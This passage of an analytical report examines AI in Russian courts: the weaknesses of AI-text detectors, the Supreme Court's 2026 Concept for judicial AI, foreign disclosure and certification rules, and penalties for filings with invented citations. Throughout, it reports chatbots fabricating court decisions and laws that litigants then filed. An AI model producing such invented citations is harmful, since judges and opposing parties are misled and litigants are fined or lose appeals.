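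Kirichenko also compared four ways of scoring the same texts. When models were told to avoid typical features of AI writing, three methods rated their texts as more human, but the fourth, which used a language model as the rater, rated them as more AI-like. In one case, removing only the emphasis marks changed the rating from confidently AI to human. A party could remove these marks by accident when pasting a draft into a court form.

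The language of a detector's training data also matters. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, but caught just 71% of the AI texts in a non-English test. Its errors on non-English text would mostly be missed AI texts, which would help people who had used AI.

Free detectors can also flag human writing as machine-written. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) ran five public English-trained detectors on Kazakh texts from before ChatGPT. The worst flagged 81% of the human passages. The rate may differ for Russian, but a clerk who used an English-trained detector on Russian statements of claim would be taking the same kind of risk.

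### Why generated passages have no clear edges

Life.ru reports that the Samara court asked which passages were generated. But a filing may not divide cleanly into AI passages and human passages. After several rounds of revision, a single sentence may contain the lawyer's facts, the model's word order and a verb that the lawyer changed back.

Researchers who study mixed texts have to define which sentences count as AI-edited. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) used nine versions of each human document, with a model editing a growing share of the sentences. They counted every sentence selected for rewriting as AI-edited, however little the model changed it. Detectors often had more trouble with the intermediate versions than with the untouched or fully edited text.

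Desai and colleagues used some of these documents in their own test. They counted even the most lightly edited texts, in which a median of 2% of the words had changed, as AI prose. Pangram's developers apply that kind of label only above a certain amount of editing. Because the definitions conflicted, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on AI-edited human texts. A lawyer in Samara must also choose between these definitions, and the court gives no guidance.

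Even with a fixed definition, programs often miss AI-written passages in long documents. Tolstykh and colleagues' detector found 84% of the AI passages in texts of up to 200 words, but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. A fifteen-page claim is well over 2,000 words. The detector was usually right when it marked a passage, so the main danger is that a judge would assume a person wrote an unmarked page. In one part of a Chinese test, *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a program designed to find where authorship changes found no change in 71% of the texts that mixed human and AI writing.

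The source of an idea is even harder to trace, because a lawyer may take an argument from a chatbot without copying a sentence. Desai and colleagues tested whether AI models could detect this kind of borrowing in stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-made in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. AI-made ideas would probably be harder to recognise in legal arguments, since most lawyers with the same debt claim would make much the same points.

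### How many flags would be false

Even an accurate detector can produce many false flags if few filings involve AI. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and a court runs 1,000 filings through it. These rates are illustrative.

| | 100 filings used AI | 400 filings used AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI filings correctly flagged | 90 | 360 |
| Human filings wrongly flagged | 45 | 30 |
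| All flags | 135 | 390 |
| Share of flags that are false | 33% | about 8% |
| AI filings missed | 10 | 40 |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the first, it wrongly flags 45 of 900 human filings and correctly flags 90 AI filings. The second has fewer human filings and four times as many AI filings, so a larger share of the flags are correct. A judge therefore needs some idea of how common AI use is to tell how likely a flag is to be right.

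The result also depends heavily on the rate of wrong flags. If that rate rose to 31%, as in Kirichenko's worst round, the detector would wrongly flag 279 of the 900 human filings, and about three quarters of all its flags would be false. Ozaman made a similar calculation from rates measured on Kazakh texts. If 5% of texts were AI-written, 93% of one public detector's flags and 97% of another's would be false.

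In an experiment in St Petersburg, Daria Lebedeva took five claims from each district court and five from the magistrates in each district. According to Российская газета, three detection programs classed 147 of the 220 claims, or 67%, as written with AI. The newspaper does not name the programs, give their error rates or explain how Lebedeva combined their results.

If the programs together performed like the illustrative detector, the true share of AI claims would be about 73%, because the missed claims would outnumber the wrongly flagged ones. If they wrongly flagged 52% of human claims, as Kirichenko's classifier did with academic prose in its worst round, the true share would be about 39%. Using three programs can increase wrong flags. If each independently flags 5% of human texts by mistake, and a flag from any one of them counts, together they wrongly flag about 14%.

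Lebedeva could easily narrow this range by running the same programs on 220 claims from 2021. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so nearly every flag would be false.

Lebedeva also reported that AI had written 75.8% of the text in the flagged claims, and treated the other 24.2% as human revision. Karr and colleagues warn against reading scores this way, because no one can tell from a score what edits were made or how much of the thinking was the author's. A low score also does not show that the citations are real. Ten cassation appeals scored only 5–7% each, although most of the fines reported so far arose from cassation appeals.

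### What a judge can establish without the party's help

A judge can establish without the party's help that a cited decision is not in the database, that a quotation is wrong, or that a figure contradicts the contract. Such errors justify questions and perhaps a fine, whether a person or a neural network wrote the text.

Alena Nikitina, a technology lawyer, told Российская газета that non-existent cases and laws are the obvious signs that could prove a neural network wrote a claim, and that a formulaic style proves nothing. She is right about style, but an invented case may have come from a website or a careless colleague. A chatbot's closing offer to "make the text more formal", left in the filing by mistake, would be much better evidence of AI use.

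A detector's flag on a Russian filing is at most a reason to check the citations sooner. It would be a poor basis for finding that a party lied about using AI, especially if the only evidence is one score from an unnamed program. Results also vary between detectors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram and GPTZero classified 118 of 1,000 articles differently. A judge who pastes a claim into a commercial detector may also be sending a company's trade secrets to an outside firm.

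A judge cannot verify some parts of a disclosure from the filing, such as which system the supplier used, which sentences the model drafted before the lawyer revised them, or whether the lawyer read both decisions. The judge can test the last point at the hearing by asking what a cited decision was about and why it supports the claim. A good answer doesn't prove that the lawyer read the decision before filing, but a lawyer who cannot answer gives the judge reason to doubt it.

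### Saved prompts, drafts and logs

Saved records can support a disclosure much better than a detector can. Tolstykh and colleagues were able to label the AI passages in texts that people had edited because they had kept the AI originals and could compare each final text with its original, character by character. The supplier's lawyer could do much the same for paragraphs 12–19 by saving the model's first draft and comparing it with the filed version in a word processor.

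Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. This advice applies fairly well to courts, because this evidence shows how a text was written. However, Karr and colleagues did not test how well the approach works, and a litigant has more money at stake than most students.

Records can also mislead, because a party can delete a chat, edit an exported copy or show the log from one account and leave out another. A log can show that AI produced a particular paragraph, but not that it had no part in the rest. A party that says it used no AI can offer only the document's revision history. A steady series of small changes makes human drafting more plausible, although someone could retype a chatbot's answer. If a party relies on a log as evidence and the opponent argues that it is fake, the dispute may turn into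 a forgery claim.

Prompts may reveal a client's doubts about its case, so a lawyer has good reason to keep them out of the court file unless someone challenges the disclosure. Records of checking are less sensitive. The supplier's lawyer could save both decisions from the database, mark the quoted passages and note the date of the comparison. The judge and the customer could then read the decisions themselves, though these records would not prove that the lawyer had read every page.

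## What Russian courts disclose about their own use of AI

No report describes a rule requiring Russian judges to tell the parties when AI has helped to analyse their case or draft the judgment. The court in Samara, by contrast, asks parties to report their own use of AI. This difference will matter more as judges adopt AI. The Supreme Court plans for it to generate 30–50% of the courts' draft documents by 2030.

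### The September 2026 Concept

The target comes from the Concept for introducing AI into court proceedings, a policy document that the Supreme Court's chairman, Igor Krasnov, approved on 3 September 2026 by order No. 59-P. Ananyeva (2026), in *Более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ как инструмент для работы*, quotes its central principle that AI is a tool to help the judge, "not a replacement", and that a human always makes the final decision. In November, Krasnov approved a broader plan for digitising the courts. According to order No. 73-P (2026), that plan leaves how, and how much, courts use AI to the September document.

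The main reason for the Concept is workload. Krasnov said in February, in the Supreme Court's *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год* (2026), that the average magistrate, a judge who hears minor cases, handles 490 cases a month. That leaves about 20 minutes per case in a month of 21 eight-hour working days. More than 3,500 judges' posts were vacant at the start of the year. Krasnov added that technology was a way to make justice more accessible and improve its quality, not an end in itself.

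The permitted tasks cover nearly every stage of a case. According to Life.ru's *ИИ для 95% судей* (2026), AI is to check incoming documents for formal defects, identify the type of dispute and the right court, and calculate the court fee. During hearings, it is to transcribe speech and find relevant law and past decisions. It is also to build chronologies, look for contradictions in the parties' positions and evidence, and help draft rulings and judgments.

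Парламентская газета lists the targets for 2030:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Judges who regularly use the courts' AI services | Over 95% |
| Hearing records prepared with AI | Over 90% |
| Draft court documents generated with AI | 30–50% |
| AI drafts that judges approve without substantial changes | At least 80% |
| Accuracy in analysing evidence and finding contradictions | Over 90% |
| Time taken by simple, standard cases | Down 20–30% |
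| Complaints, and decisions overturned or amended | Down 15–20% |

The first target is for regular use, so a judge who has the software but prefers to work without it would count against the target. RBC's Perm edition, in *В Прикамье оценили внедрение искусственного интеллекта в судопроизводство* (2026), instead describes the target as providing 95% of judges with AI services.

The approval target is harder to defend. If AI generates 30–50% of drafts and judges approve 80% of those with little change, 24–40% of all drafts will consist mostly of AI text. A high approval rate could mean that the drafts are good or that busy judges sign them without reading closely. The target for overturned decisions is a useful but weak check on this. Krasnov said higher courts overturn or amend no more than 5% of decisions, so a fall of 15–20% would bring the share to roughly 4%. Many decisions based on bad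 drafts would also never reach an appeal court, because most people with a small claim don't appeal.

The Supreme Court was due to set up a centre for AI in the third quarter of 2026, test AI services for judges in the first quarter of 2027 and give all courts access in the second quarter, according to CNews's *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ* (2026). The Court plans to assess the first results before expanding the pilot, which leaves very little time to fix any serious problem. The centre now exists and is led by Denis Kunev, a Supreme Court judge who previously ran the information and analysis department of the Prosecutor General's Office.

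### The pilots so far

The largest pilot is for transcription. It began in St Petersburg, Karelia and the Amur, Vologda, Ulyanovsk, Irkutsk, Leningrad, Tambov, Belgorod and Moscow regions, where software transcribed more than 6,900 hours of audio, according to Российская газета's *Верховный суд утвердил концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026). The pilot now covers 21 regions, not including Samara, after eleven more joined: Udmurtia, Dagestan, Chuvashia, the Orenburg, Kemerovo, Ivanovo and Tyumen regions, the Altai and Krasnodar territories, and Russian-annexed Crimea and Sevastopol.

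Kunev says that preparing a hearing record will take minutes instead of hours. The published figures show how much audio the software processed but omit how often it got words wrong. A dropped "not" could turn a customer's denial of a debt into an admission. In the commercial courts, at least, parties can catch such errors by listening to the audio recording, and they can submit corrections within three days after the record is signed.

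It is less clear how much judges already use AI to analyse cases. According to Российская газета, Krasnov said the pilots let judges analyse cases quickly and check their decisions against the Supreme Court's legal positions. But in CNews's timetable, the pilot of AI services for judges does not start until 2027. The two accounts may refer to different software, or Krasnov may have been describing an early trial.

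Garant.ru and Life.ru both report that Russian courts have tested four large language models, but neither names the models or gives results. According to Life.ru, the developers are training the pilot systems on the Supreme Court's legal positions and on court practice. A litigant would have good reason to ask whether the opposing party supplied one of the models. Sberbank, for example, develops the GigaChat model, hosted an AI session for judges in October and sues borrowers in Russian courts, though nothing in the reports shows that GigaChat is one of the four.

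Moscow's magistrate courts introduced a document builder in 2021, a voice assistant in 2023, and a system that drafts documents in administrative cases in 2024. Российская газета counts all three as AI, though the document builder may be little more than a set of templates.

The Supreme Court also showed prototypes at AI Journey 2026, an annual conference that Sberbank organises. РАПСИ reported on 1 December that they included tools for working with case materials, searching the Court's legal positions and automating routine tasks, and one to help citizens bring a case. The Court's press service did not say how accurate the prototypes were.

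### AI help for claimants

The courts also plan to offer AI to people who file claims. Kunev described a system of prompts that would let claimants correct their documents before filing, so that the court would not return them on formal grounds. According to РАПСИ, the system could flag a debt claim with no proof that the claimant first sent the debtor a demand, check the court fee calculation, or suggest checking which court has jurisdiction. Российская газета reports that AI will also help citizens draft applications and assess their prospects.

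Neither account mentions whether claimants would have to disclose this help. Under the existing rules, that depends on what the service does. If it tells the packaging supplier that proof of a demand is missing and the supplier attaches a postal receipt, there is nothing to report under the May guidance for civil cases, because AI has generated no text and supplied no fact. Read literally, the Samara question about using AI to prepare filings would still cover this help, although the judge would learn nothing useful from an answer.

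A service that writes the claim is different, because it can misread a contract as a commercial chatbot can. As reported, neither the May guidance nor the Samara request exempts software that the court provides, so the claimant would have to report using it.

The simplest solution would be for the filing system to record which parts of the claim the service generated and attach that record to the claim. Claimants would not have to remember what the software did, and the judge would receive a more reliable account than most parties could give. The record would not cover text the claimant had pasted in from another chatbot.

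Under the lawyer Elena Korolyova's reading of the Samara request, an assessment of a claim's prospects would be private research, so the claimant would not need to report it. But it creates a separate problem for the courts, because a claimant may reasonably wonder whether the judge will also see the court software's prediction that they will lose.

### The safeguards

#### Human review

The most important safeguard is that a judge must check every AI draft. According to РАПСИ's *Логика судебного акта и галлюцинации ИИ* (2026), Kunev said that the case file must support every fact in the draft and that every legal reference must be genuine and applicable. When the software finds two different dates for the same obligation, it must identify the documents and passages where they appear, and the judge decides whether the difference matters.

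The software may also show a judge what punishments other courts have imposed in similar cases, but Kunev said that a punishment is not justified for a particular person just because it is common.

These are sensible rules, but they depend on judges having time to follow them. A magistrate with 20 minutes per case can't read a file closely enough to notice what an AI summary has left out. Flagged contradictions are easier to handle than omissions because the judge knows which two documents to open.

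#### Invented citations

The Concept lists invented laws and court decisions among the risks of using AI. According to Kunev, the courts plan to reduce this risk by using official sources, including Supreme Court decisions that have entered into force, and by checking that each cited document exists, that the software has described it accurately and that it answers the question.

РАПСИ opens its report by saying that AI in the courts will not hallucinate, which goes further than Kunev's quoted remarks. Magesh and colleagues found that a tool that searches real law can still cite a decision that does not support the point, so the judge would still have to read the decision.

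#### Case data

Kunev said the services would run only on a closed network, with a ban on sending data to public clouds and a log of every user interaction. Life.ru reports that the Concept also favours Russian technology and does not provide for using public AI services for court work. BFM.ru's *Правовые эксперты* (2026) summarises lawyers' view: AI is a good assistant in court work, but personal data is an important issue.

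A closed network protects case data only if judges use it. Until the approved services reach every court, an overworked judge may be tempted to paste a case file into a public chatbot, and the official log would have no record of the judge doing so.

### Whether a judge has to tell the parties

The safeguards let the court system supervise its judges but do not inform the parties about the use of AI. In the published accounts of the Concept, the log is kept for later checks, and nobody mentions giving litigants access to it.

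In November, Sergei Okhotin, head of the Centre of International Law, proposed letting parties find out when AI has substantially influenced the preparation of a decision and demand a check. His proposal is further evidence that they have no such right now. According to RT, the change would require courts to keep records of what the AI did and to set rules for access that prevent pressure on the judge.

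The Commercial Procedure Code does not require a judge to name the software that produced the hearing record or the first draft of a judgment. It requires the judgment to include, among other things, the judge's name, the name of the person who kept the hearing record, the facts, the evidence and the reasons. The code was written before the question of disclosing AI use arose, either for courts or for parties' filings.

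A judge who preferred not to answer could also cite the secrecy of deliberations, since the code forbids judges to reveal what they discussed when reaching a decision. Saying that software transcribed the hearing or drafted the summary of the facts would not reveal those discussions. Disclosing the judge's prompts would come much closer, because they might show which outcomes the judge considered.

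The log raises the same difficulty inside the court system. If it records every query, anyone who can read it may learn what doubts a judge had during deliberation and how the judge reached the decision. The Concept lists loss of judicial independence as a risk, but the published accounts do not specify who may read the log.

### Appealing because a judge used AI

An appeal based only on the judge's use of AI would probably fail. The Concept is an order on how the courts work, not a law that gives litigants rights. The code lists the procedural errors that always require an appeal court to overturn a judgment, and the use of software is not one of them.

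The closest ground on the list concerns who made the decision. РАПСИ reports that the Supreme Court recently treated the signature of a judge who had not heard the case as an unconditional reason to overturn the decision. A party might argue that a judgment written by AI has the same defect, because the judge who signed it did not decide the case. The argument is weak if the judge read and adopted the draft. It would be much stronger if the judge had signed without reading it, but a party could seldom prove that.

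A breach of the secrecy of deliberations is also on the list. The code bars outsiders from communicating with judges while they deliberate, so the losing party would have a better argument if the judge had asked a public chatbot how to rule than if the judge had used a closed court system. A court would first have to accept that a chatbot, or the company running it, counts as an outsider. No Russian court is reported to have decided this, though the Supreme Court, in its review of AI cases, asks lower courts about appeals based on a judge's use of AI.

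Appealing against the error itself is more practical. If a judgment says the supplier delivered on 17 September but the delivery note is dated 7 September, the supplier can point to the note without showing what caused the mistake. Nor does it have to show the cause if the judgment cites a decision that does not exist, although the appeal court may still uphold the judgment if the result was right.

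### Whether the rules are unfair to parties

The complaint of unequal treatment is partly premature. The Samara judges began asking about AI in October, before the planned pilot of services for judges, and Samara is not one of the 21 transcription regions. There is no evidence that these judges use AI themselves. The complaint will be stronger from mid-2027 if all courts receive the services on schedule.

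The duty to check already applies to both judges and advocates, since Kunev expects judges to do what the Supreme Court advised advocates to do in September. But in Samara the court also asks the party to describe the check.

The usual defence of this difference is that the judge is responsible for the decision. Kunev said that the judge assesses the circumstances, applies the law and bears full responsibility for the text, and that this principle was not open to broad interpretation. Olga Tisen, rector of the Russian State University of Justice, also said that a living person would decide cases. The parties receive reasons that they can challenge on appeal. Judges' assistants have long helped draft judgments, and nobody expects a judgment to identify the paragraphs they wrote.

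But a lawyer is also responsible for a signed filing, and the judge and the opponent can check every citation in it. Lawyers have also long had junior colleagues draft their claims. If judges need not disclose their use of AI because they are responsible for the final text, the same reasoning seems to apply to parties.

A better defence is that parties and judges are in different positions. A party wants to win and may choose any chatbot, while a judge should have no stake in the result and is supposed to use an approved system that logs each query. These differences justify asking parties more questions, but they don't justify telling parties nothing about the court's own use of AI, because a judge's mistake has greater consequences. The opponent can answer a false statement in a claim before judgment, but a false statement in the judgment can cost the supplier 1,000,000 roubles unless a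 higher court corrects it.

The defence based on written reasons also fails where judges give few or no reasons. In simplified cases, a commercial judge may issue only the outcome and write out the reasons later if a party asks for them or appeals. Court orders for undisputed debts, which judges issue without a hearing, contain hardly any reasoning. Simple, standard cases are also the ones the Supreme Court hopes to speed up by 20–30%.

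Some lawyers are satisfied with the current plan. Vesti's *Профессор МГЮА оценила концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026) reports that Elena Galyashina, a professor at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, called the Concept progressive and said it took account of citizens' and judges' concerns. She emphasised the routine work that AI could remove. She is probably right to be satisfied with the plan for that work, since few litigants would benefit from knowing that software had calculated a court fee.

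Okhotin is more worried about the judge's final say, which RuNews24's *ИИ подскажет, судья решит* (2026) warns could become a formality. Okhotin thinks that AI can find contradictions in witnesses' testimony, but that the judge has to decide whom to believe. Okhotin's test of "substantial influence" would exclude transcription and fee calculations, but would probably include a summary of the evidence or a draft of the reasons. The test's weakness is that judges would have to decide for themselves what was substantial, and might sincerely underestimate how much a fluent draft had shaped their decision.

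A rule based on tasks would be easier to apply. The judgment could include a sentence stating that the court's AI system had summarised the evidence or drafted the reasons, and that the judge had checked the result against the file. The judge could take this information from the log in almost no time. The supplier would then know to compare the summary with its own evidence before the deadline for an appeal. To discourage hopeless appeals, the code could provide that the use of AI is not in itself a ground for overturning a judgment.

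## Disclosure rules in other countries and how they have worked

Courts abroad have dealt with AI-written filings in three main ways. Some require parties to disclose that they used AI, some require a certificate that a person checked the content, and others rely on the duty of candour, which already forbids lawyers from misleading a court. The Samara judges ask for both disclosure and an account of the checking. The best-documented disclosure rule is Canadian, and almost nobody complied with it in its first year.

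### Rules that require disclosure

The Federal Court of Canada, which hears immigration cases and other federal matters, introduced its rule in December 2023 and revised it on 7 May 2024. The revised version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires litigation documents that contain AI-generated content to declare this in the first paragraph. If AI generated only part of the text, the declaration must identify the paragraphs. The packaging supplier could comply with one sentence naming paragraphs 4–6 and 12–19. It would not have to describe how it checked the text, though the court urges parties to check it.

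A party has to make the declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only suggests changes that a person considers and makes by hand. The rule covers only material prepared for litigation, so the supplier could attach a contract that a chatbot wrote in 2025 and not have to declare it. As Life.ru describes it, the Samara request has neither limit.

The co-author test works less well for legal research. Justice Alan Diner explained in a video for litigants that a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that the cases exist (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). Diner exempted ordinary legal research software, but many research products now include generative AI, and a lawyer may not notice which part found a case.

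The court was still enforcing the notice in October 2025, according to *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025). There has been no sign of a replacement since.

American rules vary by court and sometimes by judge. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a February consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, quotes two that require disclosure. One, from the September 2024 local rules of the Northern District of Texas, requires parties who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on its first page. The judge can then order them to identify the AI-written parts.

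The other is a standing order, which applies to every case assigned to the judge who issues it. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania issued his in May 2025. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing must disclose it, identify the generated portions, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they verified every citation. These requirements are similar to the Samara questions. The main difference is that parties in Pennsylvania know the requirements and the possible penalties before they file.

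The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, issued in April 2026, is closer to Samara in its timing. It lets the court demand disclosure whenever it considers this appropriate, and anyone who files documents should be ready to explain which AI they used, how and why. The court relies on a statute that lets it give directions on any matter of practice and procedure, whereas a Samara judge has to derive a similar power from several articles of the Commercial Procedure Code.

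Courts are still adding rules of this kind. A bankruptcy court introduced a combined disclosure and certification form on 1 January 2026, according to *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, 2025). But Judge Fuentes, an American judge, withdrew his AI order because he considered it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

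### Rules that require checking

On 20 November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, became the first federal appeals court to approve a rule on AI in filings. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to comply. According to РАПСИ, which cites Reuters, lawyers and people representing themselves must confirm that a human checked the document before filing. The checker must make sure that every cited source exists, that the quotations are accurate and that the decisions support the argument. The last check is the most demanding because it takes more than a case-number search.

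News accounts differ on whether every filing needs the certificate. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes mandatory review of filings "that use artificial intelligence", while РАПСИ's summary of the duty contains no such condition. If only AI users had to certify, each lawyer would first have to decide whether a grammar tool or a search summary counts, which would be unnecessary if the rule covered every filing.

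The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept receiving AI material that nobody had checked, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in September. The Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, had considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit received only a few comments on its draft. Two more years of invented citations may have weakened the objection, or lawyers may have got used to such rules.

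Some trial courts already have certification rules. One federal judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires everyone who helped draft a filing to certify that the citations are real and that a person reviewed any AI-drafted language, even if someone later edited it. The sample certificates include one for people who did not use AI, so a missing certificate cannot be taken to mean that no AI was used. It is unclear from Life.ru's account of the Samara request whether people who did not use AI must also say so.

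The Eastern District of Texas at first required only people without lawyers to check AI-generated content in their filings. In October 2025 its chief judge extended the requirement to everyone, after the court saw more filings with unverified AI content, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

### Courts that rely on existing duties

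The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, which hears bankruptcy appeals in the same region, does not require a separate certificate about AI use. Its order treats every signature as a certification under the ordinary bankruptcy rules and makes parties responsible for what they file, however they wrote it. If a document contains false material that apparently came from AI, the panel strikes it out and gives the party 14 days to file a corrected version. The Russian courts that fined StroyAktiv and TsSS also relied on general duties, but there are no reports that they let either company correct its filing.

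#### England and Wales

Lawyers in England and Wales do not routinely have to disclose AI use. Under guidance for judges from October 2025, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, though this depends on context. Lawyers who file invented citations breach their professional duties. The court can admonish them, order them to pay costs, refer them to their regulator or, in serious cases, start contempt proceedings.

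The same guidance treats people without lawyers differently. If a judge suspects that such a person used a chatbot, the guidance considers it appropriate to ask whether they did and what checks for accuracy they made, if any. An English judge can therefore ask much the same questions as a Samara judge, but asks them in response to something in the document.

The Civil Justice Council largely kept this position in October 2026. Its final report does not recommend a general declaration about AI use for lawyers' claims and arguments and rejects a general duty to name the AI tool, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The Bar Council (2026), which represents barristers, had told the consultation that existing professional standards were robust enough.

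The Council makes an exception for evidence. It wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, because witnesses should give evidence in their own words. Experts may use AI, but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test the result, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

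These are recommendations, and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules still has to act on them. At least one judge has already given such an instruction, in November, according to So (2026) in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*. In a 2025 survey that the Council cites, a fifth of the 525 experts had used AI in their expert work. The Samara questions, as reported, do not cover experts.

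#### Ukraine

The foreign decision closest to the Russian fines comes from Ukraine. On 15 January 2026 the administrative chamber of its Supreme Court refused to open cassation proceedings on an appeal that relied on several Supreme Court resolutions that did not exist. The Ukrainian Judiciary's *Submission of procedural documents citing non-existent Supreme Court resolutions and legal positions* (2026) explains that this conduct breached the duty to use procedural rights in good faith. Russia's Commercial Procedure Code imposes the same duty.

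The judges inferred from the citations that the appellant had used AI, but did not establish it. They wrote that using AI was not in itself prohibited, but treated filing AI-generated documents without proper professional checking as bad faith, which a court may regard as disrespect. Carelessness is enough under this approach, which avoids the difficulty in the Vologda court's warning about "deliberate" misquotation. The summary mentions no fine or duty to disclose.

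### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samara request, October 2026 | Parties whom the judge asks | The judge's request | None reported for silence |
| Federal Court of Canada, revised May 2024 | Lawyers, parties and interveners | AI-generated content in a litigation document | None in the notice |
| Judge Arteaga, May 2025 | Lawyers and people without lawyers | Use of generative AI to prepare a filing | Monetary sanctions, referral to the bar, or any other sanction |
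| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Lawyers and people without lawyers | Filing a document, or filing one prepared with AI (accounts differ) | Loss of an argument or the whole appeal, monetary sanctions, costs, discipline |
| Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel | Everyone who files | Signing a document | Striking out, with 14 days to correct |
| England and Wales, current position | Lawyers | Putting material before the court | From admonishment to contempt proceedings |

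### Foreign penalties

The nearest thing to a penalty for failing to disclose AI use is a Canadian order from June 2025. An associate judge of the Federal Court ordered an immigration lawyer to pay 100 Canadian dollars personally. The lawyer had not disclosed AI use, and the court noticed because two cited cases did not exist. The case appears to be *Hussein v Canada*, which Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* summarises. The court could not find several authorities and had to issue several directions before counsel admitted using Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration lawyers.

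Chief Justice Paul Crampton called the order "a signal" and warned that larger sums or contempt proceedings could follow. It's hard to know how much of the 100 dollars was for failing to disclose AI use and how much was for the invented cases. The same problem arises in *Arora v. Canadian National Railway*, where the court criticised a man without a lawyer for both undeclared AI use and invented citations, according to Canadian Lawyer. A court will seldom discover undisclosed AI use in a filing with no mistakes, so in practice the penalty falls on people who would be in trouble for their mistakes anyway.

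Other courts have imposed far larger sums in cases that were not about disclosure rules. An Ontario lawyer has to pay 31,150 Canadian dollars for submitting fabricated case law (Wilson, 2026, *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law*). An Australian migration lawyer received a personal costs order of about 9,000 Australian dollars for courtroom conduct that included misuse of AI (Neilson, 2026, *$9k penalty for lawyer's 'unacceptable' use of AI*). Both lawyers were ordered to pay personally, whereas the Russian courts fined the parties.

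Courts also penalise people who represent themselves. In August 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife 1,000 dollars for citing four invented decisions, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026) also reports that he filed them after a lawyer had told him the cases did not exist. In the same month a Nova Scotia court dismissed a man's whole appeal after he blamed AI for misleading filings, according to Mach's *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (2026). Dismissal is a much harsher penalty than a fine for someone with a good case.

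### How many parties disclose

By November 2024, about ten months after the Canadian notice, the Federal Court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Crampton says in CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'* that the total for the year was "only three or four" in almost 28,000 filings, which is about one in 7,000.

Nobody knows how many of those filings contained AI-generated text. Crampton said that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. This is a poor guide to the filings, because people who attend such talks may use AI more than other lawyers, and many may use it for emails rather than court documents. But these differences can't explain why there were so few declarations. If only 5% of the filings contained generated text, 1,400 needed a declaration and at most four had one. Even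 at 1%, only about one in 70 complied.

Crampton thought there might be few declarations because people were not using AI, did not know about the notice, or were ignoring it. The court posted videos explaining the notice to make more people aware of it. The English video had just over 400 views after its first few days, and in October 2025 Crampton still described declarations as very few. He gave no new count, so compliance may have improved somewhat, though not to a level he considered acceptable.

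The notice may still have had some effect, since a lawyer could read it, check every citation more carefully and still not make the declaration. Nobody measured how often Federal Court filings contained invented citations before and after December 2023. The count is also a poor guide to Samara, where a judge puts the question to a particular party in a particular case. That is much harder to overlook than a general notice on a court's website, so I expect many more answers there.

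### Whether invented citations have become rarer

Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who tracks court cases involving hallucinated citations, found that the number of these cases fell worldwide in 2026. According to Henderson, Charlotin attributes the drop to greater awareness and better language models. He does not list disclosure rules as a cause, though publicity about them may have contributed to the awareness.

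Charlotin's count, like the Russian Supreme Court's review of AI cases, misses cases that nobody noticed. The count can also change while the quality of filings stays the same. It would fall if judges stopped writing about fake citations because they had become routine, and rise if more courts started checking. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so the count cannot be converted into a rate. The worldwide figure that Kommersant reported in July has the same limits.

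A better test would compare similar courts with and without a rule, checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each. The samples would have to be large. If 2% of filings contained an invented citation and requiring a certificate halved that share, 1,000 filings from each court would include about 20 bad filings without the rule and 10 with it. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the rule had no effect. The Tenth Circuit could run a simpler version by comparing samples of its own filings from before and after 1 January 2027, although improvements in the models would make the rule's effect harder to isolate.

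AI can invent citations, but it may also make some filings clearer. Sue Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, said that when people represent themselves, many judges find documents prepared with AI more useful and easier to understand than those prepared without it, according to SUD.UA's *Judges increasingly prefer documents prepared with the help of AI* (2026). This is second-hand opinion rather than measurement, and the judges may not always know which documents involved AI. The claim is still plausible, because a chatbot can turn a confused handwritten grievance into numbered points.

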